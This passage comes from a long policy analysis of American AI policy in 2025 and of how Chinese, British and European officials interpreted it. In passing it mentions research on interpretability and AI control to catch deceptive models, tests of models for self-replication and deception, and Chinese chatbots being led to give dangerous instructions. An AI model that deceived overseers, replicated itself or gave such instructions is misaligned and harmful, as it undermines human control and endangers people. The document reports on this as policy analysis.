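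In the first, the White House admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers know in general how a language model works but often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The White House therefore proposed that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a model), AI control systems, and robustness against people who try to trick a model into misbehaving. The government would also prioritise these subjects in its next research plan and invite academics to test AI systems for weaknesses at a hackathon.

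Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have wanted this kind of work for years. The White House gave a different reason for it: the armed forces cannot rely on systems they don't understand when lives are at stake. A breakthrough in interpretability would help to catch a deceptive model whatever the reason for funding it, but a Chinese general who read that reason in the plan would have learnt that the Americans wanted better weapons.

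In a second section, on testing frontier models, the White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI would lead the tests in partnership with the developers. The White House reasoned that because America is ahead, dangers found in American models are a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. This is a sensible reason to test one's own models first. It also means that the leading country meets each new danger first, which is an argument for caution that the White House did not make.

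It also did not say what should happen if a model failed. There is no threshold above which a developer must submit to testing and no power to delay a release. The White House did not even bring back the reporting duty in Biden's order.

The White House was firmest about biology, warning that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. They would probably have to order genetic material from a company that makes it, so the point of sale is a good place to stop them. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen the sequences customers order and check who the customers are. It asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" and a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. It planned to work with allies later to spread the system. The administration treated a catastrophe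 as possible and proposed measures to prevent it, but laboratories and their suppliers would bear the trouble and expense, and AI developers would pay nothing.

Other recommendations covered data centres that could resist attack by a foreign state, a body for sharing warnings about threats to AI systems, and plans for responding when AI fails in critical services. The White House gave CAISI a part in more than a dozen of the plan's recommendations, a lot of work for a centre of its size.

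All of these tasks are instructions to officials. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies hosted at Georgetown University, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector. The White House specified no funding for the research and testing it recommended, so whether either happened depended on later budgets.

### Where it pulled the other way

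Elsewhere in the plan, the White House tried to remove or discourage rules on AI. It called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and proposed the following:

- Agencies that hand out money connected with AI should consider how strictly a state regulates the technology, and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective.
- The Federal Communications Commission should examine whether state AI laws interfere with its own work.
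- Officials should review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden, and try to change or cancel past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".
- NIST should take misinformation, diversity and climate change out of its guidance on managing AI risk.

The last of these has little to do with catastrophe. The pressure on states has more to do with it, because Congress had passed no general law on AI safety and states were the most likely source of binding rules. The White House said it would not interfere with "prudent laws" that were not too restrictive, but didn't say which laws qualified. A state legislator could not know whether a bill requiring safety tests would cost the state money, and that uncertainty might be enough to discourage such a bill.

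The White House also encouraged developers to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It had good reasons, because start-ups and academics need such models and China will supply them if America doesn't. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and users can train away its safeguards. The White House left the decision to release a model to its developer and did not discuss how open release fits with its own fears about pathogens.

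The plan called for selling American chips, models and software to allies while denying advanced chips to adversaries. It proposed new controls on parts for chip-making machines and suggested checking where chips had ended up. Allies that exported what the US restricted could face tariffs. One contributor to the Atlantic Council's collection of reactions called the approach to partners "all sticks, few carrots". The White House also wanted American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that set technical standards. Herr found this ironic because the State Department had just closed the office responsible.

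China appears in the plan as a censor, a competitor and a destination for smuggled chips. The White House did not propose resuming the two governments' Geneva talks on AI risk, or any other exchange with Beijing about shared dangers. For a worried Chinese reader, this omission is better evidence than the talk of dominance, because the Americans would have given up very little by offering to talk.

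### Two speeches at the United Nations

Two months later, Trump made something like an offer, though not to China in particular. He told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and that an AI system everyone could trust would verify compliance. He blamed the last pandemic on reckless experiments overseas. He also said that AI could be dangerous as well as enormously useful.

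The proposal was surprising because the convention, which has banned biological weapons since 1972, has no inspectors, and the United States itself rejected a draft agreement on verification in 2001. Trump did not explain how AI would detect a hidden laboratory or who would run the system. But he had named a possible catastrophe, suggested an international check on it, and hoped the United Nations would play a constructive part.

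The next day Kratsios represented the United States at a Security Council debate on AI that South Korea had convened. He said "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", and he also rejected global governance of AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* took this as a refusal of any international oversight. He also said that "bureaucratic management" would not lead to a flourishing future, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

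His immediate target was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations launched on 25 September. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes it as an annual meeting at which governments will discuss the safe development of AI, the needs of poorer countries and how national rules fit together. Such a meeting falls far short of centralised control. Axios (2025) concluded that if AI caused a disaster, the United States might stand outside any global agreement on how to deal with it.

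The two speeches are compatible. Trump wanted an American-led effort to enforce an existing weapons ban, while Kratsios objected to international bodies governing AI itself. In the Action Plan, the White House had also supported cooperation among "like-minded nations". But Kratsios's position lasted longer as a slogan. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said the administration had rejected global governance of AI "many times" and rejected it again.

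### How easily could the Americans change course?

A foreign analyst would have wanted to know how firmly each of these statements and acts bound the government. The last column gives rough judgements of the money, time and political embarrassment involved.

| Signal | What officials said | What the government did | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming of the institute, June 2025 | Lutnick attacked "censorship and regulations" | Kept tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; told CAISI to resist foreign regulation | Almost none for the name, which has changed again since; more for lost staff |
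| Testing agreements, renewed and extended in May 2026 | Commerce promised tests before release | Renegotiated two agreements and added three companies | Low, because the agreements are voluntary |
| Race language in the Action Plan, July 2025 | America must achieve "global dominance" | Set the aim for agencies, with no direct effect on companies | No money, but some embarrassment at home |
| Research on interpretability and control | Frontier AI is "poorly understood" | Recommended a DARPA programme without naming a sum | Low until agencies commit money and people |
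| Screening of genetic material | AI could help people make pathogens | Recommended an enforceable rule for federally funded institutions | Low before the rule takes effect, moderate once suppliers have adapted |
| Pressure on states | Funds should not go to states with "burdensome" rules | Told agencies to consider state rules when awarding money | Low for the White House; states cannot recover the time lost |
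| Support for open-weight models | Open models have strategic value | Promised a supportive environment and left release to developers | Low for the policy; nobody can recall published weights |
| Trump's proposal on biological weapons, September 2025 | AI should help to verify the ban | Announced an international effort without details | Very low at the time of the speech |
| Kratsios's rejection of global governance, September 2025 | The United States "totally" rejects it | Opposed a central role for international bodies | Little money, but more embarrassment each time officials repeat it |

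## How did Chinese officials and experts read the American signals in 2025?

Chinese officials and experts who spoke publicly about American AI policy in 2025 complained mainly that the United States was trying to hold China back. A few described the American turn towards deregulation. Hardly anyone accused the Americans of ignoring the danger of a catastrophe, which would have been the best evidence that the new American tone had changed Chinese minds. Two of the most important Chinese warnings of the year also came before Vance spoke in Paris, so they could not have been responses to his speech.

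### Two warnings that predate Vance's speech

On 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding belongs to the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, and heads the party's commission on science and technology. The Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai published the official account in *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). He compared AI with driving on an expressway, where nobody dares to accelerate without being sure of the brake. He said that if countries fell into "a disorderly competition", the result would be a "gray rhino", a very likely but neglected danger. He wanted the United Nations to play the central part in preventing it, as it had with nuclear safety and biosecurity.

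*AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, called this the first time anyone had applied both phrases to international competition in AI. Officials seldom call a specific risk a gray rhino, and when they had done so in finance, the government tended to act as well. Concordia AI therefore thought that top leaders had become more concerned.

Ding promised that China would not engage in "reckless" international competition, in Concordia AI's translation, or "excessive" competition, in the official English text. Ding named no other country, but somebody who saw only Concordia AI's version might think the remark accused the Americans of recklessness.

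Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025) interprets Ding's speech as implying that "China is not the US". That is plausible, but Trump had been in office for one day, so Ding had almost no new American rhetoric to react to. The speech doesn't fit the containment reading or the recklessness reading very well, because Ding was warning about an unrestrained AI race, regardless of who took part.

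Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, blamed the United States at a side event in Paris on 10 February, the day before Vance spoke. She said that years of American efforts to block China's technological progress had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

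She also explained why this mattered for safety. At a 2019 round table in Beijing, she had told Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt that people would find a way to keep AI under control if the two countries worked together. If the countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". In Paris she described two levels of safety concern, the risks of using AI and the risks of developing it, and added geopolitical interference as a third.

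Fu argues that American containment makes loss of control more likely because it makes cooperation impossible. On her account, it hardly matters whether the Americans take safety seriously in their own laboratories. By that reasoning, Biden's chip controls were at least as dangerous as Vance's speech. CISS published her remarks on 15 February, four days after the speech, without adding any comment about Vance.

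### The answer to Vance

The Chinese Foreign Ministry commented on Vance's speech the next day because a journalist asked about it. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), shows that Agence France-Presse asked for a response to Vance's claims that authoritarian regimes used AI to control their citizens and subsidised cheap technology for export, and to the American refusal to sign the summit statement. The agency did not ask about Vance's "hand-wringing" line, the most dismissive in the speech, so Guo did not have to say what China thought of it.

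Guo replied that China was working hard to advance AI and said, "We take the safety and security of AI seriously". China had helped developing countries and favoured open-source technology, Guo said, and it opposed drawing ideological lines, "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology. Those objections express, in China's usual diplomatic language, the view that the United States is trying to contain it, and they were a natural answer to a speech in which Vance had promised to keep AI away from adversaries. Readers might compare the sentence on safety with the American position, but Guo mentioned neither Vance nor the United States and introduced the whole reply as something China had stressed more than once.

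Chinese state media stayed close to this line. In Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025), Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, called hegemony the main barrier to the advance of AI. *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025), from the state's international broadcaster CGTN, slightly strengthened Guo's sentence to say that China "prioritizes AI safety". It quoted Vance on the cost of regulation and took its criticism from Westerners, including Dario Amodei and a British fact-checker who thought Britain had risked its credibility. It did not quote the remark about hand-wringing, though that would have suited an editor who wanted to show that the Americans were careless.

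On the same day, five Chinese scholars, led by Fu Ying, answered questions from French journalists, and China Daily (2025) printed the main points. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, said the United States did not want China's AI to develop fast and was hurting itself by withholding chips. Jiang Feng, who chairs an institute for global governance in Shanghai, said the attempt to contain China might backfire. Xiao Qian, Fu's deputy at CISS, complained that Chinese companies had lost partners in Southeast Asia because of the American Entity List, a trade blacklist, and that some Americans wanted to turn AI into a tool of global dominance. Wu Shicun, an expert on the South China Sea, came closest to discussing safety when he compared AI governance with the traffic rules that followed the invention of the car. None of them mentioned Vance's remarks on safety from the day before.

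The scholars were talking to the French. Jiang told them France was a great nation whose people were "meant to perform grand operas, not only serenades". A complaint about American bullying suited an audience that had just heard Vance attack European regulation, so the scholars' words are better evidence of what they thought might appeal in Paris than of how they analysed the speech.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sounded more worried about safety itself. *Paris AI Summit* (ap Dafydd, 2025), a CGTN report from the summit, quoted Zeng as saying that many companies now chose not to talk about ethics and safety, which was "completely wrong". Zeng had earlier briefed the UN Security Council on the possibility of human extinction from AI, so the remark probably reflects a real concern that the dangers are being neglected. But Zeng criticised companies in general and did not mention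 Washington. In the same report, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the Chinese government, said that people could still decide how far and how fast to go with AI.

### Deregulation and the "tech right"

*Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025), a fairly detailed Chinese reading of the AI Action Plan, was published in English on 10 September. Xiao thought that Trump wanted American technological leadership, as Biden had, but pursued it through deregulation. Xiao traced this approach to an ideology of "permissionless innovation" that puts technological progress before "precautionary oversight", and also described a drive to build data centres at "wartime speed".

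Xiao attributed all this to the influence of the "tech right", conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who favour free markets and dislike "woke culture". Xiao named David Sacks, Michael Kratsios, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, and wrote that the plan reflected the movement's core principles.

Xiao could have followed the phrase about precautionary oversight with a charge of recklessness, but did not discuss what might happen without the precautions. The article does not mention catastrophe, loss of control or the renaming of the AI Safety Institute. It also omits the plan's provisions on testing frontier models, screening genetic material and understanding how models work. A reader who relied on Xiao would have thought the Americans less interested in safety than the plan suggests, but would not have learned that weaker American interest in safety might be dangerous for China.

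*Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai, 2025), a Chinese-language article published in the *Pacific Journal* in October by two scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, came closest to describing American policy as reckless. It said the policy put innovation first and kept regulation to a minimum, and called it *qu lunli hua*, roughly "stripped of ethics".

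That is strong language, but "ethics" is a broad word, as "AI safety" was when Kamala Harris used it. It can cover bias and privacy as easily as catastrophe. In the same sentence, Lu and Cai listed systematic sanctions and the rebuilding of alliances, which belong to the containment reading. They also saw considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety and on stopping the spread of intelligent weapons. They probably would not have chosen those subjects if they had thought Washington was indifferent to disaster.

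Chinese comment on the renaming of the American institute is even harder to find. Perhaps nobody in Beijing thought it important, or the people who did wrote about it in unpublished reports.

| Speaker and date | Standing | Subject of the comment | Charge against the United States | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding Xuexiang, 21 January | One of China's seven top leaders | AI governance in general | None by name | Other: warning about an unrestrained race |
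| Fu Ying, 10 February | Former vice foreign minister | Prospects for cooperation with America | Blocks China's progress and so makes AI harder to control | Containment |
| Guo Jiakun, 12 February | Foreign Ministry spokesperson | Vance on authoritarian regimes; the unsigned statement | None by name; opposed stretching "national security" | Containment |
| Shen Yi, 12 February | Professor at Fudan | Cooperation on AI after the summit | Hegemony | Containment |
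| Yao, Jiang and Xiao, 12 February | Academics speaking to French media | American technology policy | Tries to hold China back | Containment |
| Zeng Yi, February | Scientist and UN adviser | AI companies | None | Other: neglect of safety by companies |
| Xiao Qian, 10 September | Deputy director at CISS | The AI Action Plan | Deregulation led by the "tech right" | Other: ideology |
| Lu and Cai, October | Scholars at Tongji | American AI policy under Trump | Sanctions, minimal regulation, loss of ethics | Mostly containment, with a hint of recklessness |

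### Public words and private belief

Chinese leaders may not have thought the Americans reckless, but Guo's reply is not evidence either way. A spokesperson works from an agreed text, and Guo's objections were much the same as those Chinese officials had raised under Biden. The reply would have been the same whether or not Vance's speech had alarmed the leadership.

State media are a slightly better guide, because their editors choose among many possible attacks on the United States. They seldom called the Americans reckless in February 2025, although they had an obvious motive to do so when Europeans were annoyed with Vance and the charge would have had no downside. This suggests that the people who decide what foreigners should hear were not thinking much about American carelessness about catastrophe. The inference is weak, though, because those people may simply have had instructions to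 talk about hegemony.

The position of Chinese scholars is more ambiguous. Many leading scholars advise the government, which gives their views weight but limits what they can say. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize essay, Yaqi Li, who has held research posts at several Chinese institutes, observed that Western researchers cannot easily tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the state's message. That doubt affects which joint projects they can attempt.

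Texts written in Chinese for Chinese readers deserve more weight, since their writers had less reason to try to impress foreigners. In December 2024, before Trump's return, the head of an office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the security services, published one such text, an essay on AI and national security that Concordia AI summarised. The essay rejected developing AI first and governing it later, and recommended preventing its use for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also listed developing AI more slowly than other countries as a risk.

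If that view is common among Chinese security experts, the American talk of dominance would have worried them a good deal because they would have seen a danger in losing the race, as Vance did when he told Ross Douthat what might happen if America paused alone. Their worry would have had little to do with how carefully American companies test their models.

### A Chinese safety body, launched in Paris

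A group of Chinese institutions used the Paris summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. The fullest account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, based on dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents.

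CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research institutes under the industry ministry. Its best-known figures are Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao. Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people were creating a species far more powerful than themselves and would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about it.

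In their launch document, the founders called for scientific agreement on red lines, ways to curb the spread of dangerous models, and early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". No American official said anything comparable in Paris.

Singer and colleagues traced the launch to worries among Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, the Bletchley summit, and a Communist Party decision in July 2024 to build a system for supervising AI safety. Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the Chinese institute, and in September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations with almost the name later used at the launch. The launch was not a reply to Vance, and the contrast with him, though convenient, was a coincidence.

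CnAISDA also does much less than its counterparts. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Singer and colleagues could not find any staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues thought that the government backed it mainly because China wanted a seat in international discussions, but that the experts who built it sincerely feared catastrophe.

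They expected CnAISDA to have trouble working with Washington because the renamed American institute's future was uncertain, the administration stressed opportunity over safety, and attitudes in both countries were hawkish. They took some comfort in the Commerce Department's decision to keep many of the institute's functions.

If the rhetoric affected contact between the two sides, it did so by removing a subject they could discuss. An American official whose superiors had just dropped the word "safety" would have found it awkward to propose meeting a Chinese body with the word in its name. The Commerce Department probably did more harm in March 2025, when it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a founding member of CnAISDA, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The listing does not forbid scientists to talk, but the limits are unclear on so technical a subject, and few American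 institutions would want to test them.

### Did Beijing answer the American plan?

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. Western analysts soon treated the two as a pair, as in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* and Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?*

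The dates give little reason to think that one plan provoked the other. The Shanghai conference is held every year, and in February the signatories of the Paris statement had already mentioned the 2025 meeting. Trump's January order gave officials 180 days to produce the American plan, which made it due on 22 July, and they published it a day late. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, allowed that the timing might be a coincidence, which seems the most likely explanation.

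The contents of the Chinese plan support the same conclusion. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), says that the plan built on the initiative Xi announced in October 2023, when Biden was president. Premier Li Qiang, who opened the conference, said that AI should always remain under human control and that poorer countries should share its benefits. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* found these themes very similar to those of Li's speech a year earlier. It is also very unlikely that officials wrote and cleared the plan's thirteen proposals for international cooperation in three days.

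Chinese officials could have prepared a response in advance, since they could tell from Trump's order roughly when the American plan was due and what it would be like. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* argued that China had come to present itself as a champion of cooperation in direct opposition to American export controls and talk of dominance. It is more defensible to say that Beijing was responding to several years of American policy, most recently the July plan, than to say it was responding to that plan alone.

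The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) refers in its opening lines to "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. On safety, it proposes risk assessments, emergency responses, shared testing platforms whose results different countries would accept, a system for exchanging information about threats, and more research on interpretability. It also calls for safety guidelines for open-source developers, a subject the White House had not addressed.

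These are sensible proposals, but China issued the plan in the name of the conference rather than the central government, and Concordia AI could find no body responsible for implementing it. Just Security considered the American plan more sophisticated on frontier risks because the White House had named particular dangers and assigned agencies to test for them. It concluded that both governments treated safety as a legitimate but secondary concern, and that both seemed to think they could manage the risks after gaining a competitive advantage. A close comparison of the two plans would therefore have given Chinese officials little support for claiming that only the United States was careless.

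Mok, a researcher at Stanford, called the Chinese plan a "charm offensive" aimed above all at developing countries, and thought Beijing wanted to fill the space the Americans had left in international governance. The Foreign Ministry put an English text on its website just before midnight on the day the plan was published. This supports Mok's argument, although Mok believed the plan had been published only in Chinese, which would be odd for a charm offensive. In August Liang wrote in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, an English-language column for the state news agency Xinhua, that the plan reflected "broad international consensus".

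Li also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. In September, at the UN Security Council, China endorsed multilateral oversight of AI while Kratsios rejected centralised control. The United States had changed its position, whereas Beijing had long preferred to deal with AI through the United Nations. China Focus therefore overstated China's part when it called this a reversal of the roles the two countries had played two years before. Still, China now looked like the responsible power without having to change its position or criticise anybody. The government evidently valued the conference as a platform, since Xi gave the keynote in person in July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

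### Caution abroad, haste at home

In late August, a month after the Shanghai conference, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued an "AI+" directive telling ministries and provinces to spread AI through the whole economy, with targets of 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* found one item on AI safety risks in the directive, at the very end. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped to draft it, said the drafters had agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk".

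The directive is more authoritative than the plan from Shanghai, and officials hoping for promotion will study it more carefully. Its priorities are also close to those Vance set out in Paris. Somebody who agreed with Zhou would have found it familiar when Vance put opportunity before safety. That similarity may help explain why so few Chinese officials called the Americans reckless.

Sceptics think China's talk of safety is mostly for show. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese media, argued that Beijing sees AI mainly as a way to raise its international standing, and that safety language serves the same end. Colville cited an official commentary whose author expected a new Chinese safety framework to "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. When Colville's group tested leading Chinese chatbots, it easily got them to give dangerous instructions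 that American competitors had learned to refuse. Colville allowed that some Chinese scientists might be sincere, but said nobody should assume that the government shares their priorities or that they can change its mind.

Open-source AI is Colville's best example. Chinese companies and industry bodies know about the risk of misuse, but any real remedy would make the models less accessible, and the government has made openness part of its national strategy. The White House had accepted a similar tradeoff in its plan.

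The record of Chinese companies is mixed at best. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models. CnAISDA released a slightly broader version in Shanghai. Concordia AI counted five new signatories besides the original seventeen, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers by the same authors as the Carnegie paper, reported that DeepSeek and others were missing from the second round. It also found that no Chinese company that signed the 2024 international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though it called compliance elsewhere patchy too.

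There is also evidence that Chinese officials took AI risks seriously, and some of it comes from documents that the government did not write for foreigners. In February 2025, the government added AI safety to the list of risks that officials must monitor under the national emergency plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. In April, the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed them, told the Shanghai conference in July that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight.

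At the same conference, Yu Xiaohui, who heads one of the industry ministry's research institutes, warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published tests of 18 leading models for dangers including self-replication and deception. AI Frontiers considered this a significant step, though the field remained much less mature in China than in Britain or the United States.

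Chinese leaders therefore appear to have taken the risk of catastrophe somewhat more seriously during 2025 while pushing AI into the economy as fast as they could. They had begun both efforts before Trump took office. Neither the emergency plan nor the accounts of the Politburo's session give American attitudes as a reason, and Zheng's warning about speed applied equally to Chinese and American companies.

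## How did Britain, the European Union and other governments read them?

Britain, the European Union and America's other partners buy American AI and rely on American protection, but they also want AI industries of their own. Their leaders rarely, if ever, publicly accused the United States of being careless about catastrophe. Most of what they said and did in 2025 makes better sense as a response to commercial pressure and, later, to doubts about whether America was a dependable supplier. But their silence is weak evidence that they did not think America reckless, because governments that depend on Washington have good reason not to say so publicly.

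### From safety to security

British experts noticed the change in American policy before Vance's Paris speech. In *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), published four days earlier, the London think tank Chatham House described a "comparatively brakes-off approach" to regulation and asked whether Britain and the EU could lead on AI safety.

On the day of the speech, an MP asked Lord Vallance, the British science minister, whether Trump's repeal of Biden's order had affected Britain's planned AI law or its institute's partnership with the Americans. Vallance replied that there was no bill yet and that the institute was "going ahead exactly as it always has", according to the transcript in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025).

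Three days later, on 14 February, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Those statements are hard to reconcile, since Sunak had asked the institute to study social harms as well as extreme ones.

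The announcement did not mention loss of control, so Meyer (2025) concluded in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at the potential for "AI running amok". That was a reasonable guess, but it was wrong. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and must be "avoided at all costs". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated in a letter to the chair of the Commons committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

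Like Vance, Kyle promised growth in his speech. He said that Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" and assured companies that testing would not keep them out of the market. But he also told the audience that people could get round the safeguards of every model the institute had tested. A minister could evidently promote AI as an opportunity and still name the worst danger, so Vance could have mentioned it without abandoning his theme.

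### Was Britain following Washington?

Many observers thought Britain was following the American lead. Axios (2025) reported the institute's coming name change alongside Vance's line about hand-wringing, and Meyer wrote that Britain appeared to be falling into "lockstep" with Trump. The best evidence for this is that Kyle told the Munich conference the institute's staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", three days after Vance had promised American AI free of ideological bias.

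Vance's speech probably had very little to do with the changes at Britain's institute. Officials are unlikely to have arranged a new name, a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic in three days. They had known since November that Trump would be president, so they had plenty of time to adapt, but they also had their own reasons. The government badly wanted economic growth, and a week before Trump took office it had published an AI plan that put innovation first. On the day of Vance's speech, Vallance said that over-regulating a fast-moving technology would kill it, though he added that missing a danger would also be a problem. Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name nearly four months before the Americans did.

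The legal scholar Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, made the fullest case that Britain had aligned itself with American priorities. The paper pointed out that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to "public accountability". The case is convincing on vocabulary and bias. The paper also argued that both countries' institutes now dealt only with security, defined as protection from outside threats and malicious people. Kyle's remarks on loss of control contradict that, at least as a statement of what Britain intended.

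Other British critics worried mainly about everyday harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that bias had been dropped from the AI Security Institute's remit, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw a turn towards using frontier AI for defence.

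Britain's missing AI law matters more than the name. Kyle had said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary promises on safety testing binding. By March 2025 there was still no bill, and Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, said its members had asked Vallance whether the delay was a response to Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European rules. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) also quoted the government's answer that it was still refining its proposals. If ministers did delay the bill to please Trump, Britain lost a safeguard against catastrophe, as well as some work on bias, because of American pressure.

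The choice of the word "security" suggests how British officials read the Americans. They picked a name that emphasized tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and they dropped the work on bias and speech. If they wanted to please Washington, they probably saw a government that was hostile to regulation and content moderation but still interested in national security, rather than one indifferent to catastrophe. That reading turned out to be roughly right when the Americans renamed their own institute in June.

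### Europe's answer in Paris

European leaders replied to Vance at the summit mostly by talking about competition. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that AI needed people's confidence and "has to be safe", and defended the AI Act as a single set of rules for the whole bloc. But she acknowledged that the rules were a burden and promised to "cut red tape", as Adamson and Madhani reported. She announced that a European initiative had reached €200 billion in AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. French President Emmanuel Macron said "We're in the race" and offered Europe as a "third way" that would regulate AI without smothering it or depending too heavily on the United States or China.

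In their reported replies, neither leader accused the Americans of risking catastrophe. Von der Leyen's sentence on safety could imply a contrast with Vance, but the reason she gave was public confidence, which companies need to attract customers.

On the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted a work programme that included withdrawing the AI liability directive, a 2022 proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among those who had to pass it. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to sixteen months. The requirements had been due to apply from August 2026.

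The Americans were certainly applying pressure. In January, Trump had called European fines on technology companies "a form of taxation". Vance had also made a threat that was much more persuasive than a speech about optimism, suggesting that the United States might rethink its commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on Musk's social network, X.

But Europeans were already worried about their own competitiveness. In September 2024, before Trump won the election, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that complicated technology rules were holding European companies back. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the AI Act. The Commission could not have drafted the liability withdrawal in reply to a speech given the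 same day, and it had a practical reason for the later delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. American pressure probably helped Europeans who already wanted lighter rules, but it is hard to show that it did more.

The EU kept the rules most relevant to catastrophe. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control, and the Commission did not propose suspending those duties in November. So Europe's retreat, like Britain's change of name, affected policy on bias and everyday harms more than policy on extreme dangers.

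### The network loses the word too

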